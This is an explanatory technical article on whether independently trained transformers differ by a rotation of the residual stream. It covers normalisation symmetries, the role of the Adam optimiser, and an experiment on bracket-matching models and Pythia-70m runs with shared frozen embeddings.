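# Matching Weights versus Matching Activations: What Shared Embeddings Show When Comparing Independently Trained Transformers

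## What can differ between two training runs of the same transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and computes a score for every possible output at each position. Almost all current language models are transformers. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many batches of data. A number called the seed fixes the random choices. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) retrained a family of small language models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Each new seed changed the initial weights and the contents of the batches, while the architecture, code and body of text stayed the same.

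Two training runs of the same transformer end with different weights. It is harder to tell whether they have learned different things, because many different sets of weights can carry out the same computation. This matters to researchers who study the internals of trained networks, since a tool built on one run is much more useful if it also works on another.

### One token's path through the model

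In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on strings of brackets. When the model reads an opening bracket, it looks up that token's row in the embedding, a matrix with one row of 64 numbers for each token, and adds a vector that encodes the position. The sum is the first value of the residual stream, the vector of width *d* (here 64) at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream does no processing of its own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is this first value plus everything the layers so far have added.

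An attention layer moves information between positions using several heads, four in this model. Each head multiplies the stream by small matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the current query with the keys at the current and earlier positions, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Another matrix turns that average back into a vector of width 64, which the layer adds to the stream. McCann identified a head that weights all tokens so far equally and averages +1 for every opener and −1 for every closer. Multiplying that average by the number of tokens so far gives the current nesting depth.

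The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), does the multiplication, and it works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 256 numbers, one for each of its neurons, and sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU function). A second matrix turns the result into a vector of width 64, which the layer adds to the stream. One attention layer and one MLP make up a block, and the bracket model has two blocks.

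Before each read, the model normalises a copy of the stream so that its overall size does not matter. The method here is RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced as a simpler form of an older technique: it rescales the vector without first subtracting the mean. In the notation of *MXNorm* (2026), slightly adapted, coordinate *i* of the normalised vector is

$$N(x)_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2}}$$

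where γ is a list of learned gains, one per coordinate. After the last block the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding, the output matrix that turns the final vector into scores. The whole computation is then a short loop followed by one multiplication:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(N(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(N(x)), \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\, N(x)$$

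Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices. A feature such as nesting depth therefore doesn't have to be stored in any particular coordinate, as long as the matrices that write it and the matrices that read it use the same location.

### Outputs, weights and activations

Outputs are the easiest things to compare across runs because their labels are fixed. The score for "depth 3", for example, means the same in both models. But two seeds don't always give the same answers. The bracket runs come very close, since each gets almost every answer right, but language models agree less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how consistently seeds picked the same answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), and found a value of only about 0.5 at the end of training. McCann's claim that independently trained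 transformers "compute the same function" is therefore nearly exact for the brackets and rather loose for the language models.

Weights are harder to compare because many settings of them produce identical outputs (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). In the simplest case, swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, reorders the weights without changing the function. The neurons in a 256-neuron MLP can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁶ ways, so subtracting one run's weights from another's, entry by entry, shows very little about how their functions differ. Researchers therefore use parameter-level alignment, in which they search for the relabelling or rotation that brings the two sets of weights closest before measuring the gap.

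Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing a particular input. To compare them, one feeds both runs the same sequences and records the vectors at the same site, meaning the same point in the network. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two models clearly disagree in their outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the disagreement, but that two models with the same outputs may still have quite different activations. The second case is the one that matters for the bracket runs.

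### The same content in rotated coordinates

A residual stream with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose run A stores nesting depth along the first axis and, along the second, a flag that is 1 once the string has broken the rules. A position at depth 2 after the string has broken the rules is then the point (2, 1). A later layer can read the depth by taking the dot product with (1, 0), which gives 2.

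If run B stores the same content rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, this position becomes the point (−1, 2). Run B's later layer reads depth with (0, 1), which again gives 2. Run B has lost no information, and its outputs are the same. But applying run A's reading vector (1, 0) to run B's activations gives −1, which is the flag with its sign reversed and is unrelated to depth.

A quarter turn is a mild case, because depth still has an axis to itself. After a turn of 30 degrees the point (2, 1) becomes roughly (1.23, 1.87), and both coordinates mix depth with the flag. The reading vector turns to (0.87, 0.5) and still recovers 2. This works for any rotation or reflection *Q*, in any number of dimensions, since such a matrix satisfies *QᵀQ* = *I* and so

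$$(Qx)\cdot(Qr) = x^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,r = x\cdot r$$

Klabunde and colleagues note that the distances and angles between points also stay the same. Two strings that are close together in run A are close together in run B. Only the position of the whole cloud of points relative to the axes differs.

Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", so one could rotate it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. This is true of the architecture, but in trained models some coordinates do turn out to be special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this effect to Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers.

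### A tool that depends on coordinates

The reading vector in the two-dimensional picture has a real counterpart in the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write it as two steps:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

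The encoder takes the dot product of the activation *a* with many fixed vectors, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. Each remaining result measures how strongly one direction is present. The decoder adds up the corresponding columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> to get the reconstruction *â*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. McCann's SAEs have 8 or 32 times as many directions as the stream has coordinates, which gives 512 or 2,048 directions for the bracket model.

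The usual score for a reconstruction is explained variance (EV):

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar{a}\rVert^2}$$

where *ā* is the mean activation. Suppose a single coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs. The mean is 2 and the squared deviations from it add up to 2. A perfect reconstruction has no error and scores 1. One that returns 2 every time has squared errors that add up to 2, and scores 0. If the SAE returns 3, 2 and 1, the squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, and the score is 1 − 8/2 = −3. Those last reconstructions have exactly the right mean and the right spread. They score worse than a constant guess because they vary in the wrong direction, so a negative EV is no sign that the underlying information is absent.

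EV is also a limited guide to whether an SAE has found anything meaningful. On synthetic data with known directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the type of SAE that recovered those directions best was among the worse ones at reconstruction. But when Chanin (2026) audited six common measures of SAE quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, none distinguished between SAEs as clearly and consistently as reconstruction error did. McCann uses EV for the narrower purpose of testing whether a tool fitted to one run can rebuild the activations of another, and it is a sensible choice for that.

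### McCann's experiment

McCann, an independent researcher working on a single consumer graphics card, set out to test whether the difference between runs amounts to a rotation of the residual stream. The main test bed is the bracket model. Its task is a version of Dyck-3, a standard formal language of correctly nested brackets in three families, such as round, square and curly. At every position the model must give three outputs:

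- the identity of the current token, which is a copying task
- the depth, meaning the number of openers still unmatched, capped at 8
- a validity flag, which is 0 until the first error and 1 from then on

For the string "( [ ] )" the correct depths are 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the flag stays at 0. In "( [ )" the flag switches to 1 at the last bracket because a round closer cannot match a square opener. It then stays at 1 for the rest of the string. Half of the training strings are well formed and half are random, with lengths from 2 to 62.

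The model has 104,448 weights. Its dimensions imply that 98,304 of them are in the two blocks, 320 are normalisation gains, and the remaining 5,824 make up the embedding and three output matrices, one for each task. McCann manipulates this last group, which is under 6 per cent of the model.

In the shared cohort, seed 0 trained normally from random weights. McCann then gave seeds 1 to 4 seed 0's trained input and output matrices, froze them, and trained each run's interior from scratch. The independent cohort consists of five more runs, seeds 100 to 104, that have no learned weights in common. (All ten runs encode position with the same fixed formula.) Independent runs differ both in the directions they attach to tokens and outputs at the boundary and in their interior weights. McCann held the boundary fixed in the shared cohort so that only the interior differences would be left to explain.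 *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's informal write-up, adds that this coordination was meant to make the analysis of weights tractable.

A third group of runs tests whether the findings depend on brackets. These are nine runs, released by van der Wal and colleagues, of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text. Pythia-70m is about 680 times the size of the bracket model (McCann's paper mistakenly says five times). *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the family, reports 18.9 million weights outside the embedding and unembedding. Those two matrices therefore hold close to three quarters of the model's weights, compared with 6 per cent in the bracket model.

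| | Shared cohort | Independent cohort | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Learned weights in common | input and output matrices | none | none |
| Width *d* of the residual stream | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| Blocks | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Task | brackets | brackets | next token of English text |

To compare the weights of two bracket runs, McCann searches for the relabelling and rotation that bring one as close as possible to the other. The score is the mean squared error that remains in the worst-matching matrix. To compare activations, McCann trains an SAE on one run, applies it to another run's activations on the same inputs, and records the EV before and after fitting a rotation between the two runs.

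The design limits how far the results generalize. Every comparison within the shared cohort is with seed 0, whose matrices the other four seeds inherited, so the cohort supplies four pairs and a single choice of frozen matrices. There is also no Pythia cohort with a shared boundary, so the experiment's evidence about the effect of sharing comes only from the bracket model.

McCann found that in that model, sharing the input and output matrices improves the weight score about fourteenfold. The hidden activations of the same runs still do not match.

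## Which coordinate changes leave a transformer's output unchanged?

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the model's output the same for every input. A fair comparison of weights has to allow for all of the architecture's symmetries. The most important one for McCann's experiment is a rotation of the whole residual stream.

### Rotating the residual stream

The derivation is shortest if activations are rows, so that *x* is a row of *d* numbers and each matrix multiplies it from the right. Let *R* be any rotation or reflection, which means that *RRᵀ* = *I*, and suppose that every vector *x* in the stream becomes *xR*. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, four changes to the weights make up for this:

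1. The stream starts as *e* + *p*, the token's row of the embedding plus the position vector. Multiply both by *R*, and it starts as (*e* + *p*)*R*.
2. A matrix *A* that reads from the stream computes *xA*. Replace it with *RᵀA*, and the rotations cancel: (*xR*)(*RᵀA*) = *x*(*RRᵀ*)*A* = *xA*.
3. A matrix *B* that writes to the stream turns an internal vector *h* into *hB*. Replace it with *BR*, and the stream after the layer is *xR* + *hBR* = (*x* + *hB*)*R*.
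4. The unembedding *U* reads from the final vector, so it becomes *RᵀU*. The scores are (*xR*)(*RᵀU*) = *xU*, the same as before.

After step 3 the stream is again the old stream times *R*, so step 2 applies again in the next layer. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) turns this into a proof by induction over the layers. Because of the cancellation in step 2, the rotated model has exactly the same queries, keys, values and neuron activations as the original, and only the vectors in the stream differ.

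In the earlier two-dimensional picture, the same position was (2, 1) in run A and (−1, 2) in run B. Suppose a layer in run A adds (1, 0), which raises the depth to 3 and gives (3, 1). The matching layer in run B adds (0, 1) and gives (−1, 3), which is (3, 1) rotated by a quarter turn.

### One rotation for the whole stack

The layer's output matrix has to rotate with the stream. If run B's layer had added (1, 0) instead, as it would if its output matrix still had run A's orientation, the stream would be (0, 2). Run B's reading vectors would then give a depth of 2 instead of 3 and a flag of 0 instead of 1.

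The skip connections are the reason. In a plain network without them, each layer can have its own change of basis, because the next matrix can undo it. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write out this general case. A transformer instead carries *x* past each layer with no matrix on the way. Suppose the stream enters a layer as *xR* and should leave it in some other orientation *T*, as (*x* + *u*)*T*, where *u* is what the layer originally added. The skip connection delivers *xR* regardless, so the layer must now add the difference:

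$$(x+u)T - xR = uT + x(T-R)$$

Rotating the layer's output matrix produces *uT*. The other term is a linear function of the stream itself, which the original layer did not have to compute, and rotating the layer's matrices won't produce it. If the stream's vectors span all *d* dimensions, this term is zero for every input only when *T* = *R*. The same argument applies at each layer, so the same rotation must apply from the embedding to the unembedding. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, describes this as a coupled rotation of all the matrices that touch the stream.

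At width 64, a rotation has 2,016 free angles, and the number doesn't grow with depth. If two runs differed only by this symmetry and by changes inside their layers, a rotation fitted at one site would work at all the others. McCann fits a new rotation at each site, which is a weaker test than using the same rotation at every site.

### What normalisation permits

A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so dividing by the root mean square causes no trouble. The gains do. Let Γ be the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Up to an overall scale, a reading matrix receives *x*Γ in the original model and *xR*Γ′ in the rotated one, and the cancellation in step 2 requires that

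$$\Gamma' = R^{\top}\Gamma R$$

The model stores one gain per coordinate, so Γ′ must also be diagonal. Suppose two coordinates have gains 1 and 3. A quarter turn gives gains of 3 and 1, which the model can store. An eighth of a turn gives

$$\Gamma' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the model has nowhere to put the −1s.

Sweeney's theorem generalises this. With the gains left in place, an RMSNorm transformer allows signed permutations of the stream, which reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them. There are 2<sup>*d*</sup> × *d*! signed permutations, more than 10¹⁰⁸ at width 64, but they are isolated points among the rotations and reflections. The theorem rules out any other rotation if no two coordinates have the same gain at every normalisation step. Coordinates with the same gain at every step could be mixed freely. Sweeney looked for such pairs in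 the stored gains of five public models and found none, although up to 345 coordinates had ties within a single layer.

LayerNorm, the older technique, allows fewer coordinate changes because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Flipping the sign of the second entry of (1, 3) changes the mean from 2 to −1, so the centred vector goes from (−1, 1) to (2, −2). Flipping the second sign of the centred vector would have given (−1, −1). Only reordering the coordinates, flipping every sign at once, or doing both leaves the transformer's output unchanged.

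Sweeney checked the algebra on seven models, five that allow signed permutations and two that allow reorderings. Random permitted changes moved no output score by more than 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved a score by 105.8. These tests confirm that the symmetry is exact when someone applies it deliberately, but not that it relates two models trained separately.

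Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights removes the restriction. Since (*x*Γ)*A* = *x*(Γ*A*), multiplying row *i* of each reading matrix by gain *i* has the same effect as applying the gains first. Every gain can then be set to 1, which makes Γ the identity, so any rotation satisfies the condition. Folding changes neither the function nor the stream, because the gains act only on the copy that a layer reads. McCann folds the gains before searching for a rotation. Theus and colleagues show that LayerNorm, which Pythia-70m uses, can be treated similarly. Subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication that the writing matrices can absorb, which leaves RMSNorm.

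*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* directly tests full rotations on a 200-million-parameter model trained with a single normalisation gain for all coordinates. Multiplying the model's matrices by a random rotation or its transpose changed the loss of about 3.02 by a tiny amount, much less than it varies between seeds.

The choice between signed permutations and all rotations depends on what one wants to transfer. A list of the ten most active coordinates only makes sense under a signed permutation, since a general rotation spreads each coordinate over all the others. A reading vector or an SAE can be transferred under any rotation, so all rotations are the right set for McCann's comparisons of activations.

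### Symmetries inside heads and MLPs

The layers also have symmetries that don't affect the stream. Reordering the neurons in an MLP leaves its output unchanged, as the previous section described. So does multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by any positive number *c* and dividing the weights out of it by *c*, because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*). General rotations of the neurons change the output because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, as Lau and Su (2026) explain in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*.

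In an attention layer, one can reorder the heads and change the basis within each head without changing the output. The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, and the value and output matrices affect the head's output only through theirs. One can therefore insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two matrices in either product. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list only rotations for queries and keys because they apply the same matrix to both. They also point out that rotary position embeddings, which many language models use to encode position in the query–key comparison, restrict these changes further.

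McCann's search over symmetries uses only rotations within heads. Suppose two runs learned the same head, except that in one run the value matrix was doubled and the output matrix halved. The two heads would compute the same function, but no rotation would make their weights match. Some of the mismatch that remains in McCann's weight scores may therefore come from differences like this, which don't affect the output. Theus and colleagues avoid the problem for heads by comparing the products of these matrices instead of the individual matrices.

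### Aligning weights with a fitted rotation

Most earlier methods for aligning the weights of two networks looked only for reorderings. Theus and colleagues added a single rotation of the residual stream. Their weight matching method alternates between pairing up the two models' neurons and heads under the current rotation and refitting the rotation to all the weights along the stream. The refit is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. It finds the rotation or reflection that minimizes the squared distance between two sets of vectors. A slower method, learned matching, starts from this result and adjusts it by gradient descent so that a blend of the two models performs well on the task.

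Success is measured by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two models' weights, above the level expected from the losses at the two endpoints. For two small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on books, the barrier was 4.35 with no alignment. Learned matching reduced it to 1.58 with only reorderings of the stream, and to 0.41 with rotations allowed. For small image transformers on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the corresponding figures were 1.69, 0.45 and 0.

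This is good evidence that reorderings alone miss something real. It is weaker evidence that the models are rotated copies of each other, because learned matching chooses the rotation to make blended weights work, and the language models still keep a barrier. Weight matching, which includes a rotation but doesn't use the task, only reached 1.57. Most of learned matching's improvement over this came from turning the rotation slightly further, so a fairly small error in the rotation can make the result much worse.

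Signs matter too. Sweeney trained two 10-million-parameter RMSNorm models from different seeds on the same text. Reorderings alone lowered the barrier from 1.68 to 0.66, and signed permutations, which also allow sign flips, lowered it to 0.42. However, the models were trained for only 1,000 steps, and the comparison didn't include general rotations.

### Why separate seeds should end up in unrelated coordinates

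The symmetry makes rotated copies of a model equally good, so predicting which copy training will produce requires two assumptions about training.

The first is that the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. This holds exactly if the entries of each matrix are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The probability of a matrix then depends only on the sum of its squared entries, which a rotation doesn't change, so a set of starting weights and its rotated copy are equally likely.

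The other assumption is that the optimiser treats all directions alike, so rotating the starting weights rotates the trained model in the same way. Plain gradient descent meets this assumption when the gains are already folded in, because the gradient rotates with the weights. Under both assumptions, training is as likely to produce any rotated copy of a model as the model itself.

Now take two independent runs, and let *Q* be the rotation that best maps run B's activations onto run A's. If run B had come out rotated by *R*, the best fit would have been *RᵀQ*. That outcome was just as likely, so *Q* and *RᵀQ* have the same distribution for every *R*. Only one distribution has this property, the Haar measure, under which no orientation is more likely than another. The relative rotation is then uniformly random. (In the shared cohort the frozen matrices already favour an orientation, so the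 argument applies only to the independent runs.)

Caples gives an informal version in an online comment about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches of data. SGD is not biased against features that line up with the coordinate axes, but there are so many other directions that a random start is very unlikely to land on them.

The derivation holds whether or not the two runs contain the same features. Two runs that had learned quite different things would still have a best-fitting rotation, and it would still be uniformly random. A random-looking *Q* is therefore expected from how the models were initialized and trained, and isn't evidence that they learned the same features.

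### Adam and the coordinate axes

McCann trained the bracket models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Adam does not treat all directions alike. It keeps a running average of each gradient entry's square and divides that entry's step by the square root of the average. On the first step, the result depends on little more than the sign of each entry. For a gradient of (3, 1), gradient descent moves three times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam moves equally far along both.

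Rotating the same problem by an eighth of a turn changes the gradient to roughly (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but this is the direction (1, 0) in the original coordinates, so the choice of axes has changed where training goes. After a quarter turn, the gradient is (−1, 3) and the step is (−1, 1), which is still (1, 1) in the original coordinates. Singh (2026) shows in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that signed permutations are the only rotations that leave Adam's path unchanged.

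Singh also trained pairs of small transformers that computed the same function at the start and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Both models in each pair trained on the same data in the same order. Under SGD they remained equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam their outputs diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 per cent. Singh did not rotate the residual stream, but Adam updates every matrix by the same rule.

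In the stream, the effect shows up as a privileged basis. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all the coordinates and no coordinate would stand out. But in the 200-million-parameter model of *Privileged Bases*, whose stream was 1,280 wide, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that at times took unusually large values. *Privileged Bases* tested whether LayerNorm was the cause by replacing it with the single-gain normalisation, but the outliers remained. The next experiment trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer. The outliers disappeared from the stream and appeared in the coordinates that the layers' weights used. This is the evidence for the paper's provisional conclusion that the cause is Adam, which adjusts each stored weight separately.

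A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduces the outliers in a 12-million-parameter language model trained on short stories, and reports that they vanish when SGD replaces Adam. Together, these results are strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in language models, though none of the experiments used a model as small as the bracket model. Newer optimisers such as Muon don't depend on the choice of axes, but Lau and Su note that people who use Muon are often advised to keep Adam for the embedding and unembedding, so models trained this way could still depend on the axes.

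Two other features of the bracket models make the argument slightly inexact. Training adjusts a separate gain for each coordinate, so it depends on the choice of axes even under gradient descent. Training also cannot rotate the fixed position vectors, which use six dimensions.

With Adam, the argument from random starting weights therefore proves much less. Run B is as likely as any signed permutation of itself, but not necessarily as likely as a copy rotated in some other way. In the extreme case, both runs would store their features along the axes, and *Q* would be a signed permutation. If training favored the axes only weakly, *Q* would be random apart from a few entries close to 1 or −1. A typical entry in a uniformly random rotation at width 512 is about 0.04 in size, so these larger entries would be easy to see individually, but a measure that averages over the whole matrix could miss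 them.

Sweeney's comparison of two language models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, fits the milder case. The best signed permutation predicted one model's activations from the other's worse than a constant guess, with an explained variance of about −0.7. A general rotation did better, at 0.15. Only 15 of the 1,536 coordinates matched the same partner with the same sign across four sets of text. The models are successive generations rather than one model trained from two random seeds, so the low scores may partly reflect differences in what they learned.

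## What do shared frozen embeddings fix, and what do they leave free?

In McCann's shared cohort, the frozen embedding and unembedding can't rotate along with the other matrices. This removes much of the rotation symmetry, and what remains depends on how many directions the frozen matrices use.

### Which rotations remain

Activations are again row vectors, so a rotation or reflection *R* turns *x* into *xR*. The residual stream starts at *e* + *p*, the token's embedding plus its position vector. Both are frozen, so *R* must satisfy (*e* + *p*)*R* = *e* + *p* for every token and position. Applying *R* would normally change the unembedding *U* to *RᵀU*, but *U* is frozen too, so *R* must also satisfy *RᵀU* = *U*. *R* therefore leaves unchanged every vector in the span of the sums *e* + *p* and the columns of *U*.

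Suppose these directions span *k* of the stream's *d* dimensions. If *R* fixes the frozen vectors, it also fixes their sums and multiples, and so everything in those *k* dimensions. Now take a vector *y* that is perpendicular to all of them, and let *s* be any vector in their span. Since *sR* = *s* and rotations preserve dot products,

$$(yR)\cdot s = (yR)\cdot(sR) = y\cdot s = 0$$

So *yR* is perpendicular to them too. *R* maps the other *d* − *k* dimensions onto themselves. It can be any rotation or reflection there, because no frozen matrix uses those dimensions and the trainable matrices can compensate as before. This leaves (*d* − *k*)(*d* − *k* − 1)/2 free angles.

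No rotation remains if the unembedding alone has full rank, meaning that its columns span all *d* dimensions. There is then a matrix *U*⁺ with *UU*⁺ = *I*, and multiplying (*Rᵀ* − *I*)*U* = 0 on the right by *U*⁺ gives *Rᵀ* = *I*. Full rank requires a vocabulary of at least *d* entries. If only the probabilities matter, the vocabulary needs at least *d* + 1 entries, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so *R* only has to preserve the differences between columns. Language models easily have enough entries. The weight counts for Pythia-70m imply a vocabulary of about 50,000 at a width of 512, so Pythia runs that shared a full-rank unembedding would have no rotation of the stream left.

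For the bracket model, it is less clear whether the frozen weights leave *R* any freedom. Its 5,824 frozen weights make up 91 vectors of width 64: 40 embedding rows, 40 columns for token scores, nine for depths 0 to 8 and two for the validity flag. The position vectors add six more directions, for a total of 97. That is more than enough to span 64 dimensions, but *R* doesn't have to fix all of them. The model uses only nine of its 40 vocabulary entries (the six brackets and three markers for padding, start and end), so the other 31 embedding rows never enter the stream.

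| Vocabulary entries that count | Frozen directions | Largest possible *k* | Free angles at that *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 40, as inputs and as outputs | 40 + 6 + 40 + 9 + 2 = 97 | 64 | 0 |
| nine as inputs, all 40 as outputs | 9 + 6 + 40 + 9 + 2 = 66 | 64 | 0 |
| nine as inputs, nine as outputs | 9 + 6 + 9 + 9 + 2 = 35 | 35 | 406 |

The last two rows differ only in how they treat the scores of tokens that never occur. Training pushes these scores down, and as long as they stay low, changing them barely affects the probabilities. Sharing the matrices leaves at least 29 dimensions in which the stream can rotate freely if these scores are ignored, but may leave none if they must be preserved too. Counting probabilities instead of scores lowers the last two totals by three, to 63 and 32. The true *k* could be smaller than any of these limits. One of the model's tasks is to copy the current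 token, so the output matrix may well read a token along much the same direction as the embedding writes it, and those two vectors would then count as one.

Freezing the boundary doesn't affect the symmetries inside the heads and MLPs.

### What equal outputs determine

Sharing an unembedding also ties the final states of two runs together. Let *z* be the vector that the unembedding multiplies, which is the final state after normalisation and gains. If runs A and B give the same scores for an input, then

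$$z_A U = z_B U \quad\Rightarrow\quad (z_A - z_B)\,U = 0$$

If *U* has full rank, multiplying by *U*⁺ gives *z*<sub>A</sub> = *z*<sub>B</sub>, so the two final states are identical and there is no rotation left to fit. The raw streams can still differ in length, which normalisation discards, and in the scale of each coordinate, because McCann's list of frozen weights doesn't include the 64 gains of the last normalisation.

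This result does not fully apply to the bracket model, whose three output matrices have 51 columns in total, fewer than the stream's 64 dimensions. Even if two runs gave exactly the same scores, at least 13 dimensions of the final state would not affect those scores and could differ between the runs.

If the runs have separate unembeddings, both of full rank, equal scores mean that *z*<sub>A</sub>*U*<sub>A</sub> = *z*<sub>B</sub>*U*<sub>B</sub>. Multiplying by the matrix that undoes *U*<sub>A</sub> gives

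$$z_A = z_B M, \qquad M = U_B U_A^{+}$$

The matrix *M* is the same for every input, so the final states agree up to a linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves this kind of result for a large family of discriminative models, which learn to predict an output from an input. It describes the result as a property of the model class that training reaches only in the limit of unlimited data and compute. In its experiments, the learned representations came closer to agreeing up to a linear map as the models and datasets grew.

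A linear map can stretch as well as rotate, so one run could store a feature at twice the size and read it half as strongly. But in a model with RMSNorm, normalisation rules out most of this stretching. Once the gains are folded into the unembedding, every normalised state has length √*d*, and *M* must preserve that length. If it does so for *d*(*d* + 1)/2 sufficiently varied states, which is 2,080 at width 64, it has to be a rotation or a reflection. Exactly equal outputs would therefore be enough to produce a rotation or reflection at the last site, whatever happened in earlier layers, so a good rotational fit there is weak evidence that two runs share any internal features.

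Real runs only have nearly equal outputs, and these guarantee much less. If the scores differ by a vector Δ, the shared unembedding only ensures that

$$\lVert z_A - z_B\rVert \le \frac{\lVert \Delta\rVert}{\sigma_{\min}(U)}$$

where σ<sub>min</sub>, the smallest singular value, measures how strongly *U* reads the direction that it reads most weakly. If σ<sub>min</sub> is 0.01, a difference of 0.01 in the scores can hide a difference of 1 in the states.

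Probabilities show even less of the difference between runs, because they hardly change once a model is confident. Suppose run A gives the correct validity flag a probability of 0.99999 and run B gives it 0.9999. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, is then about 0.00007, below the 0.0001 threshold McCann set in advance for matching behaviour. Yet the gap between the two scores is 11.5 in run A and 9.2 in run B. Comparing seed 0 with the other four shared runs, McCann found average divergences of 0.000024 to 0.00019, with three of the four below the threshold. These runs behave alike for practical purposes, but their final states could still differ noticeably.

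### Two models that differ only in the middle

A shared embedding fixes the initial state of the residual stream, and equal outputs constrain its final state. Neither determines what happens in between, as an example with a four-coordinate stream shows.

Leave out attention and normalisation, and give each of two layers a single ReLU neuron. The input is a number *a*, which the shared embedding writes on axis 1. Layer 1 copies *a* to a spare axis if it is positive. Layer 2 reads the copy, writes twice its value on axis 2, and subtracts the copy from the spare axis. Model A uses axis 3 as the spare axis and model B uses axis 4. For *a* = 2 the stream is:

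| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| After layer 2 | (2, 4, 0, 0) | (2, 4, 0, 0) |

The final states are identical for every input, so the outputs are too, whichever frozen output matrix the two models share.

Models A and B have the same layer 1 reading vector, (1, 0, 0, 0), but their other three weight vectors differ. Layer 1 writes with (0, 0, 1, 0) in model A and (0, 0, 0, 1) in model B, and each model's layer 2 reads with the vector its layer 1 writes with. Layer 2 writes with (0, 2, −1, 0) in model A and (0, 2, 0, −1) in model B. For each of the three mismatched pairs, the squared differences sum to 2, so the mean squared error is 0.5 per entry. Over all 16 weights in the two layers, it is 6/16, or 0.375.

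Now fit a reconstruction tool to model A's activations after layer 1, using the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The simplest one that works keeps coordinates 1 and 3 and sets the others to zero. Its explained variance on model A is 1. On model B it gets the first coordinate right and misses the fourth entirely, so the squared errors are 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 14. Model B's activations have the mean (2, 0, 0, 2), and their squared deviations from it add up to 4. The score is

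$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{14}{4} = -2.5$$

Most of this error comes from the average size of the missing signal. If the tool returned a constant 2 for the fourth coordinate, the total error would fall to 2 and the score would rise to 0.5. Swapping coordinates 3 and 4 before applying the tool brings the score back to 1.

The frozen output matrix determines whether the difference between the models is a symmetry. Suppose this matrix reads only axis 2. Then the frozen directions are axes 1 and 2, so *k* = 2, and rotations in the plane of axes 3 and 4 remain free. A quarter turn in that plane moves the signal from axis 3 to axis 4 and turns model A's weights exactly into model B's.

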